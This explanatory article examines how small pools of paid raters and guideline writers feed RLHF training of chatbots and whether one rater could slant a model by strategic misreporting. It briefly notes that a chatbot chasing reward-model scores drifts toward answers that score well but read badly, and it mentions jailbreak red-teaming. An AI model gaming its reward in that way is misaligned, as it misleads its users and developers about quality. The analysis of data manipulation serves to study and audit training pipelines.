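# Small pools of raters and rule-writers behind AI models used by millions

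## How human judgments enter the training of an AI model

Companies that develop AI chatbots train them partly on the judgments of people, most of them paid, who write answers for the model to copy or who compare and grade the model's own answers. These people are few compared with the users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became the template for later chatbots. That is 30 million users per contractor, though the ratio is only an illustration because the figures are four years apart and concern different models. It shows why someone might ask whether one of those contractors could distort a model by judging dishonestly.

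Human judgments enter training late. A developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about Florida's governor, faith-based charities and the rights of plant breeders. Several kinds of people contribute to post-training, which covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant.

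| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Rater | Writes, compares or grades model answers for pay, for use in training (some sources say labeler, annotator or crowdworker) |
| Domain expert | Supplies judgments that need professional knowledge, such as a physician's, and often writes rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the answers to a task |
| Red-teamer | Tries to draw harmful or faulty behavior out of a model, before or after its release |
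| Guideline writer | Writes the instructions that tell raters how to judge |
| Specification writer | Writes the developer's statement of how its model should behave |

Many raters work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for AI laboratories. A pool is all the people whose judgments enter one model's training in a given role.

### One prompt, from rater to chatbot

Take a prompt that Lambert uses: a user has to give a presentation tomorrow, is panicking, and asks for help.

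A rater first writes a good answer by hand. Ouyang and colleagues collected such answers for about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the raters. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to reproduce the answers word by word. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model the general form of an answer and gives the rater direct control over the wording for that one prompt. However, it doesn't show the model any answers to avoid.

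The model now produces several answers of its own, and a rater states which is better. One answer might tell a panicking user to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another might begin with sympathy, then suggest a single run-through and a rest. Neither is wrong, and the choice is largely a matter of taste. Raters can also give scores, critiques or free comments, but comparisons are the typical material for the next step, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues sped up the work by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking could yield 6 to 36 comparisons. They collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

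No one could compare every answer that a chatbot will ever give. The developer therefore trains a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

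The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. The formula can also be used to infer the difference in rewards from raters' choices. If three raters in four prefer the sympathetic answer to the blunt one, the odds are 3 to 1, and the lead that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

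The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, and changes the network to reduce the total. The worse the reward model predicted a comparison, the more strongly that comparison changes it. If the model gives the sympathetic answer an 88% chance of winning, another vote for that answer pushes the prediction up with a strength of 0.12, while a vote against it pushes the prediction down with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard. The pushes balance when the predicted share of votes matches the real one. At 88%, votes for the answer are about seven times as common as votes against it, so the model still favors the majority's choice.

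The formula does not record who made each comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the underlying assumption that a single hidden reward function generates all the preferences. The formula therefore treats disagreement among raters as random noise around a common taste, and it treats dishonest comparisons the same as honest ones.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels at this stage. The raters' opinions influenced it only through the reward model, so a judgment about presentation nerves could affect an answer about a job interview.

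A reward model is a rough stand-in for what people want, and a chatbot that chased its scores without limit would drift into answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting point. The strength of the penalty is a number, beta. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to the resulting problem:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

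Here Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The smaller beta is, the further the reward can move the chatbot from the model it started as. An answer that the original model would never have produced keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, because this kind of training only reweights answers the model could already produce.

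Together, the two formulas imply that training can turn a moderate majority among raters into near unanimity in the chatbot's answers when beta is small. If three in four raters prefer the sympathetic answer and the starting model produced both answers equally often, then with beta at 1 the trained chatbot gives the sympathetic answer three times as often as the blunt one, matching the raters' votes. The ratio rises to nine with beta at 0.5, and to 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, with beta at 0.1.

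One person can barely change the result against a solid majority, but has more influence when votes are evenly split. With beta at 0.1, a drop from 51 votes in a hundred to 49 reduces the initially favored answer's share from 60% to 40%. These figures assume the exact solution, which real training only approximates because Z is a sum over every possible answer and takes a lot of computation even to estimate. A reward model also learns from thousands of related prompts at once, never from a hundred votes on one pair.

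Some developers leave out the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. This method rearranges the second formula to express the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities, then trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. It is designed to reach the same solution as RLHF from the same rater data, so switching to it does not by itself reduce the raters' influence.

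Raters' combined influence is large. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the contractors' judgments to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as a model aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They also recruited a second set of raters who had supplied no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model had evidently learned mostly tastes that the two groups shared, rather than any single contractor's quirks. The test is weaker evidence about contested topics, where a dishonest rater would have more reason to try to sway the model, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of prompts on which people disagree.

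### Rubrics, specifications and red-team findings

Unlike a comparison, which records only which answer won, a rubric states in advance what makes an answer good. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its rubric has ten criteria, half of them hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and half softer principles such as clarity. Other rubrics assign weights, for instance from 1 to 5 for things a good answer should contain, with negative points for common mistakes. During training, the chatbot tries many answers to the prompt, an AI grader scores each against the rubric, and the score serves as the reward, so whoever wrote the criteria influences how every answer is rewarded.

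Often a language model writes the rubrics too. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for automatically generating and refining them. One of its experiments trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a test of health advice, with rewards based on machine-written rubrics. The trained model then answered 500 other prompts, and an AI grader scored its answers against rubrics written by experts. In this arrangement, developers use the experts' rubrics to judge whether the automatic ones are good, but human experts supply no training signal for the training prompts.

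Specifications are further removed from individual answers. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles and a language model does the judging. Lambert describes two uses of the list. In the first, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer using one principle after another, and the developer trains it on the final version. In the second, a model receives two answers with some of the principles and picks the better one, and its choices then train a reward model just as a rater's would. OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The company has also trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to consult its written safety policies as they reason. When a model makes the comparisons, one sentence in such a document can affect far more of them than any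 rater could produce by hand.

Red-team findings enter training less directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes expert testers inside and outside the company who looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, apply a remedy and test again. The remedy may be further training or a separate filter that leaves the model unchanged. Reproducing the findings is a check on red-teamers who invent them, but not on those who find a real weakness and don't report it. Much of the searching is also automated, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

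### What current models rely on

The models of 2025 and 2026 draw on all of these sources, but the leading developers do not publish the proportions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists data from users, human trainers and researchers, along with reinforcement learning and written model policies, but gives no breakdown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers. NVIDIA combined AI feedback with human comparisons from the vendor Scale AI for several of its Nemotron models.

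According to Lambert's account of the published recipes, RLHF was the center of post-training when ChatGPT appeared and is now one part of it. Much of the computing effort has gone to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks whether an output such as a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained mostly this way, with reward models for general preferences used only in the last stage. By 2026 DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 had added a step in which developers train nine or more specialist models and merge their skills into one. A rater's comparisons may then affect the final model only through one of those specialists.

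AI feedback has not made human raters redundant. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias, meaning that an AI judge repeats the same error everywhere. Some developers therefore send most comparisons to AI judges and reserve the difficult ones for people. This leaves a dishonest rater a smaller share of the data to influence, but it could also make dishonesty harder to detect, because people then judge the cases where honest raters are most likely to disagree.

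### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that one of these people could shape a model by reporting dishonestly runs as follows.

1. The pool is small.
2. One member is therefore pivotal, that is, able to change the model's behavior noticeably by changing his or her own reports alone.
3. Some members want a different model from the one the developer is trying to build.
4. They have room to misreport, because the task leaves them enough discretion to give a judgment other than the one the developer asked for.
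5. They are unlikely to be caught.

The inference in the second premise needs separate support. If forty raters had equal workloads, each would supply 2.5% of the data, and the Bradley-Terry fit would weigh each rater's comparisons against everyone else's. Whether 2.5% is enough for one rater to influence the result depends on how evenly the other raters are split, beta (the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model), and whether one person handles most of the data on some narrow subject.

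All five premises must also be true of the same person. A rater who compares answers all day may have plenty of discretion but very little influence. Someone who drafts a specification has a great deal of influence, but colleagues can read every line of the draft. The second and fifth premises are also in tension, because the developer's tests are more likely to detect a change big enough to matter to users.

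## How many people supply the judgments

The number of users has no bearing on how much one rater counts in training, even though the contractors behind InstructGPT look few beside a billion users. If 5,000 raters share the work equally, each supplies 0.02% of the data, whether the chatbot has a thousand users or a billion. The first premise therefore supports the argument only if there are few raters in absolute terms or a handful of them do most of the work, both of which were true in 2022.

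### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI deliberately kept InstructGPT's team of raters small because, Ouyang and colleagues explain, it is easier to stay in close contact with a small group doing the task full-time. It hired them through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, using a screening test that partly selected for people who judged as the researchers did. The researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75%, and graded the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts.

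The training set for the reward model held 33,207 prompts, or about 830 per contractor. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which works out to roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons per person. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. On a typical prompt, then, only other raters' judgments on similar prompts could offset a bad judgment.

Only 19 of these people, about half the pool, answered OpenAI's voluntary survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The percentages for nationality are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The mix in the full pool may have been quite different. Ouyang and colleagues call the group "clearly not representative" of the people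 who would use the models or be affected by them.

Raters in an unrepresentative pool can still agree with one another. To see how much the choice of raters mattered, Ouyang and colleagues split theirs into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not seen, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The gap of about three percentage points suggests that none of the groups, each of roughly eight people, had very unusual tastes. However, these figures are averages over all kinds of prompts, most of which were requests to write, brainstorm or answer questions.

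Anthropic's early assistant had more contributors, but a smaller group supplied most of the judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes inviting US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays by the task, to chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed the work of those 20, used the results to list "select" workers, and then added freelancers from Upwork.

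The select group had around 30 people, about half from each site, but in a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers opted into more tasks and had a reason to finish conversations quickly, since they earned nothing for extra time. A second, larger group of Mechanical Turk workers did mostly red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

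Twenty-eight people from the select group and 115 from the larger group answered the demographic survey. White people made up 68% of respondents in the select group and 82% in the larger group, and 23 of the 28 select respondents were between 25 and 44. The finished datasets held about 162,000 comparisons. If the early pattern had lasted, the 20 busiest people would have supplied about 6,500 each.

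### The effective number of raters

A list of 143 names says little about concentration when 20 people do most of the work. A better measure is the effective number of raters, the number of equal contributors that would give the same concentration:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one rater's share of the data. Squaring the shares makes large ones count heavily and tiny ones hardly at all. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

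In Anthropic's case, suppose that the 20 busiest raters each supplied 4% of the judgments. Each adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the sum of squared shares, for a total of 0.032. If 100 other people split the remaining 20% equally, they add only 0.0004, and the effective number is 30.9. Spreading that 20% over 700,000 people raises the effective number to 31.25, and recruiting more people could not raise it further while the top 20 keep their shares.

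| How the raters divide the data | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 40 raters, equal shares | 2.5% | 40 |
| 20 raters with 4% each, the rest spread thinly | 4% | about 31 |
| One rater with 20%, 19 sharing 60%, the rest spread thinly | 20% | about 17 |
| One rater with 18%, the rest spread thinly | 18% | about 31 |

The figure of 31 is an upper limit for Anthropic's early data, because Bai and colleagues give only the combined share of the top 20 raters, and any inequality among those 20 would lower it. In the third row, the same number of people supply the same 80%, but one of them is much busier than the others. Likewise, if 15 of the 30 raters in the project's later select group supplied 80 to 85% of its comparisons and the other 15 supplied the rest, the group had the weight of at most 20 to 22 equally active raters.

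The second and fourth rows show a weakness of the measure. Both pools have an effective number of about 31, yet the most prolific rater's share is more than four times as large in one as in the other. Judging how much influence a single person could have also requires the largest share, which neither of the 2022 papers gives.

A rater's share of the data also depends on how the developer weights and filters comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the comparisons from one prompt, so a ranking of nine answers carried the same weight as a ranking of four, and a rater's share was the fraction of prompts they ranked. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison equal weight but discarded those in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference. Under that rule, a worker who usually marks strong preferences supplies more of the data than one who completes as many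 comparisons but often marks the weakest preference.

### What vendors' headcounts measure

Vendors now advertise pools hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of 2022. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals to produce training data. About 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to the Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026). According to the same article, Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, puts the network of Surge AI, another large vendor, at about a million people.

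Published contributor counts measure different things. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contributors, advertises more than 900,000 verified experts, while Scale AI claims to have deployed "millions". Mercor's network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* (November 2026). If 30,000 of them work in a given week, about one in 170 is active that week.

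Even the weekly figure overstates how many people do a substantial amount of work. Contrary Research reports that in October 2025 Mercor had over 30,000 active contractors, paid them $85 an hour on average and paid out more than $1.5 million a day. Dividing the payout by the hourly rate gives about 17,600 hours of work a day, which is 35 minutes per contractor, or the equivalent of about 2,200 people working eight-hour days. In an undated job posting, Mercor gives a higher payout of over $3 million a day, but that is still about $100 for each of its 30,000 experts. These averages don't show whether nearly everyone works a little or a minority does most of the work, as at Anthropic in 2022.

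A vendor also divides its workforce among many clients. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that AI laboratories and other businesses draw on the same network. By July 2025 the company claimed to work with all of the top five laboratories. If 30,000 people were split evenly among those five, each laboratory would have 6,000, before counting any other customer, and would then divide them among different models and tasks.

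A vendor's total can also undercount the people who work on a developer's models, since the developer may hire from several vendors at once. Contrary Research lists Anthropic, Google and Meta as clients of both Mercor and Surge AI. Adding up the vendors' totals could count the same person more than once. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, corrects for this overlap and estimates that the industry provided earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people in the United States in 2024. That total includes people who label images, transcribe speech or mark patterns in sensor readings, many of whom may never judge a chatbot's answer.

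Oxford Economics also surveyed American annotators. Of those who replied, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce, and 94% had other professional or academic activities. So most worked part-time, unlike the full-time contractors OpenAI described in 2022. The survey covers the industry in one country and cannot show who trained any particular model. Oxford Economics concludes that "relatively little is known" about these workers.

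### The size of a single project

The size of a single project is a closer estimate of the relevant pool, because its members produce one kind of data for one client. 科技迷M describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers did not tell Katya which company's model she was training, and they canceled the project within days of her arrival.

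Several hundred people is about ten times the InstructGPT team. If 300 people shared such a project equally, each would supply about 0.33% of its data. If 30 of them did 80% of the work, each of those 30 would supply about 2.7%, and the effective number of contributors would be about 47, close to OpenAI's 40. There is no public record of how the work was divided or whether the client used any of it.

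Counts for a whole product are even rougher. 科技迷M credits ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote example answers and graded the chatbot's own. That figure covers years of work and many versions of the model. Some projects that test models rather than train them use far fewer people. About 100 experts helped Mercor build the first version of APEX, a 200-task test of professional skills.

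Few published pool sizes are available for individual models from 2025 and 2026, and most of the available numbers come from vendors, which have a commercial reason to advertise large networks. A developer could resolve this uncertainty without identifying anyone by publishing, for each type of data, the number of raters, the largest share of judgments from any one rater, and the sum of all raters' squared shares.

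On the evidence available, the two pools from 2022 were small. Current models probably have more than a few dozen general raters in total, but a few dozen people could produce most of the data on a given project.

### One topic or one language

Raters judge some subjects more often than others. OpenAI's contractors tagged prompts by type, and about 1.1% of the tagged prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training data asked for a moral judgment. If that share held across all 33,207 prompts, about 365 asked for one, or about 9 per rater. These figures are approximate because the tags changed during the project and not every prompt received every tag.

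| Type of prompt | Share of tagged prompts | Implied number | Per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a moral judgment | 1.1% | about 365 | 9 |
| Involves sensitive content | 6.9% | about 2,290 | 57 |
| Asks for opinionated content | 7.7% | about 2,560 | 64 |

Only 0.3% of the tagged prompts in that training set asked for a moral judgment, which implies about 38 handwritten answers, or roughly one per rater. A single contractor may therefore have written the only example answer to a certain kind of moral question.

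Raters do not automatically get a larger share of a topic because it is small. If OpenAI had assigned the 365 moral prompts at random to 40 equally busy contractors, each would have expected to receive 2.5% of them, the same share as of the whole dataset. Chance variation would have lowered the effective number of raters only from 40 to about 36. A small topic does take less effort to misjudge, since a rater who wanted to misjudge every moral prompt they received would have needed to do so only about nine times in a workload of 830.

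A contractor who specializes can supply much of the data on one topic without standing out in overall concentration figures. One who handled 73 of the moral prompts would have supplied a fifth of the data on that topic, but those prompts would make up less than a tenth of an average workload and about 0.2% of the whole training set. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI specialized in this way. Raters wrote about a fifth of the reward-model prompts themselves, but most came from customers, which limited the raters' freedom to choose their subjects.

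Anthropic's workers had far more freedom. Bai and colleagues let them start conversations on any topic that interested them and then choose between the model's replies, so the same person picked the subject and judged the answers. At about four comparisons per conversation, someone with 6,500 comparisons would have started roughly 1,600 conversations. If a few hundred of those were on one obscure subject, that worker could have become the main source of data about it. But the researchers discouraged repetition and judged their most prolific workers partly on the variety of their conversations, so someone who kept returning to the same subject risked losing a place on the select list.

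Language divides the pool more sharply, because raters generally cannot judge an answer in a language they cannot read. An automatic classifier labeled about 96% of OpenAI's prompts as English, but Ouyang and colleagues suspect the true share was 99% or more. If the reward-model data had the same mix, about 330 to 1,300 of its prompts were in other languages, of which there were at least 20. One of these languages was Albanian, and one of the raters who answered the survey was Albanian. If the Albanian prompts went to someone who could read them, the pool for that language may have been a single person.

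Large vendors' pools also become small when divided by field and language. Scale AI advertises expertise in more than 370 fields and 65 languages, which makes about 24,000 combinations. If Outlier's 900,000 experts were spread evenly, each combination would have about 37, slightly fewer than the number of contractors who trained InstructGPT. The real distribution must be very uneven, with many English-speaking programmers and perhaps nobody for tax law in Estonian.

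Judgments about other topics also affect how a model handles a given topic, however. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages although its training data was almost entirely English, so judgments about English answers must have influenced its behavior in languages that few or none of the raters could read. This carryover reduces the influence of a lone specialist, because the reward model also learns from comparisons on related prompts.

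## What counts as misreporting by a rater

Strategic misreporting means knowingly giving a judgment other than the one the developer asked for, in order to change how the model behaves. This excludes false labels given by mistake or without hoping to influence the model. It also excludes the honest judgments of a lone specialist with unusual tastes, even though they could skew the model's answers on a subject.

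Whether a label is false depends on what the developer asked the rater. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. One answer sets out both sides and another argues for legalization. The rater prefers the second, but under the guideline, raters should favor balance on contested questions. A vote for the balanced answer is honest if the developer asked which answer fits the guideline, but false if the developer asked which one the rater personally prefers.

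### Two standards of truth

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful averaged 73.9% agreement. The group given detailed written criteria averaged 93.7%. The third group, asked whether posts met "the criteria for hate speech" but given only a short definition, averaged 72.5%.

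A dissenting label in the first group is just an opinion, while in the second it probably reflects a mistake or a gap in the criteria. The third group evidently fell back on personal views, and its members could not have knowingly broken criteria they had never seen.

AI developers have used both standards. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts the InstructGPT team, which said it was aligning the model to its own preferences as researchers, with Anthropic's 2022 team, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A rater who voted against the researchers' known wishes was departing from the task on InstructGPT, but might have been doing what the researchers asked at Anthropic.

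The standard is often unclear. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or one's own. Raters can then choose the reading that suits them and sincerely believe they are following instructions. Vague instructions give raters more influence over the model and make it harder to call any label dishonest.

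Training can also bring a rater's own preferences closer to the guideline. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned to judge behavior in a simulated delivery task by a particular statistic and practiced with feedback. They then reported preferences that fit that statistic better than those of untrained participants. A rater who has worked under a guideline for months may come to prefer what it recommends.

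*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting mathematically under the personal-preference standard. Each rater has a true reward function r, and an honest rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with r. A misreporting rater's choices follow the formula with a different function, which the rater uses to get a model they like better.

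This definition identifies misreporting from a rater's whole pattern of choices, not from any single label. A rater whose true reward for one answer is 1.1 points higher will still pick the other answer a quarter of the time, in good faith. Kleine Buening and colleagues defined it this way because a definition based on individual labels would make it harder to distinguish manipulating the model from correcting one's own random slips. The definition also works for the guideline standard if r represents the rater's sincere reading of the guideline, so a misunderstanding does not count as misreporting.

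### Disagreement, carelessness and fatigue

Raters often disagree in good faith. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In the samples the researchers read closely, answer length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while errors contributed to only 14% and 24%. A rater who always votes for the shorter answer may disagree with the others without being dishonest.

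Careless raters produce false labels without trying to influence the model. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answer deceives the developer about who made the judgment. But this is strategic misreporting only if the rater wants the chatbot's views to change the model.

Fatigue and outside pressures can also affect labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as if they were labeling without thinking.

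Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, which may have spread the work out. The students were supposed to work independently, but the near-perfect agreement on tweets labeled within a minute could also mean that they sometimes sat together and talked. They were labeling sentiment rather than comparing chatbot answers, but their labels show how much agreement among honest raters can fall in a little over two months.

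If tiredness affects raters in random directions, much of the effect averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if strain pushed many raters the same way, for instance toward answers that immediately comfort a distressed user. In one hypothetical case, a fifth of the comparisons come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That raises its overall share of votes from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.12 points. With beta at 0.1, the exact solution has the trained chatbot give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

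Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and an audit method but present no data from raters. The most direct of their five predictions is that raters increasingly favor unconditional validation as they see more disturbing material, but testing it would require a developer's private records. Their planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and measure features such as how early an answer affirms the user's feelings. A positive result would show that the measurements work, but it could not show that strained raters caused a comforting style.

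### Opinions made up on the spot

Some honest raters have no settled opinion to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no real view. They looked for unstable ratings in two datasets: PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is. They called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

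By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. These rates probably overstate the instability. The chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases, so raters in some of the other 71 may have had good reason to change their scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the two prompts differed in meaning. Even for the three pairs that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

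Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One rater had scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

| Explanation the researchers assigned | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 |
| A preference made up on the spot, with several reasonable ways to judge the answer | 14 |
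| Confusion about the task, or a failure to read the answer | 4 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 |

The researchers assigned these explanations by judgment and selected the cases because the scores differed, so the counts do not show how common each type is among all ratings. Inattention might explain many of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject of the prompt. That is a reasonable answer for the reactor prompts, but boredom seems enough to explain the scores given to "Hello".

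In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Someone who saw only the verdicts might suspect that a group of raters was deliberately making the model more permissive, when many of them may have had no firm opinion.

The design of the task can affect labels too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that the layout of the labeling screen changed the share of tweets that people marked as hateful or offensive. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that judgments also changed with the order of the items.

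Asking raters for their reasons doesn't reliably reveal whether they had a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In four trials per person, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and many defended the answer they had rejected. One praised the accuracy of a swapped answer that contained factual errors. Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Either way, a convincing written reason is weak evidence that the label was sincere.

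### Four borderline cases

| What the rater does | If the developer wants a personal preference | If the developer wants the guideline's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a guideline they dislike | False report, but not strategic | Honest |
| Silently applies their conscience instead | Honest | Strategic misreporting, if they know what the guideline requires and want to change the model |
| Guesses what the reviewer wants | False if the guess differs from their own view, but not strategic | Honest if they trust the reviewer's reading of the guideline |
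| Exaggerates a true preference | Strategic misreporting, if they want extra influence | Strategic misreporting, if they overstate how clearly the guideline favors an answer for the same reason |

The conscience case counts as misreporting only if the rater departs from the guideline silently. A rater who skips the task or explains the objection in a comment has broken the guideline openly, and the developer can discard the label. Röttger and colleagues note that raters must use their own judgment when the guideline doesn't cover a prompt. Some raters can't bring themselves to endorse a cruel joke but give no thought to the model's future behavior. Their labels are knowingly false under the guideline standard but not strategic, though the reward model learns the same thing from them as it would from strategic ones.

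InstructGPT's contractors were asked to reproduce the researchers' judgments, so guessing what a reviewer wanted was close to their job. A rater who thinks the reviewer has misread the guideline but goes along anyway is being dishonest. The usual motive would be to keep the work, so this misreporting isn't strategic.

Exaggeration is the hardest kind of misreporting to see in the data, because the rater still votes for the side they favor. On a scale that records strength of preference, the rater marks a slight preference as a strong one. In simple comparisons, the rater suppresses their doubts. Someone who would honestly choose the sympathetic answer 75% of the time might choose it 90% of the time, which doubles the apparent difference in reward from 1.1 to 2.2. Over 20 comparisons, they would cast about 18 votes for sympathetic answers instead of 15. But an honest rater would reach 18 or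 more about 9% of the time by chance, and the developer doesn't know the rater's honest rate.

### Evidence of intent

Labels alone seldom reveal a rater's motive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a single response cannot even show whether a preference existed. Showing a rater the same item more than once can help, and they suggest giving less weight to inconsistent raters. However, that weighting could favor a manipulator, because someone who always votes for the same side looks like a person with firm, genuine preferences, while an honest rater who wavers loses influence.

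The most suspicious pattern would be a rater who applies a rule correctly almost everywhere but breaks it on one topic, always in the same direction. Suppose the guideline calls for even-handed treatment of politicians, and a rater enforces it only when the answer concerns one party. That rater probably knows the rule but could still be unconsciously biased. Röttger and colleagues warn that such bias can persist even under explicit instructions.

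Timing can help rule out fatigue or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the effects of strain to grow during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. There is no particular reason to expect a deliberate slant to follow this pattern. But testing this requires timestamps, rater identities and a record of what each person saw, and public datasets often lack at least one of these.

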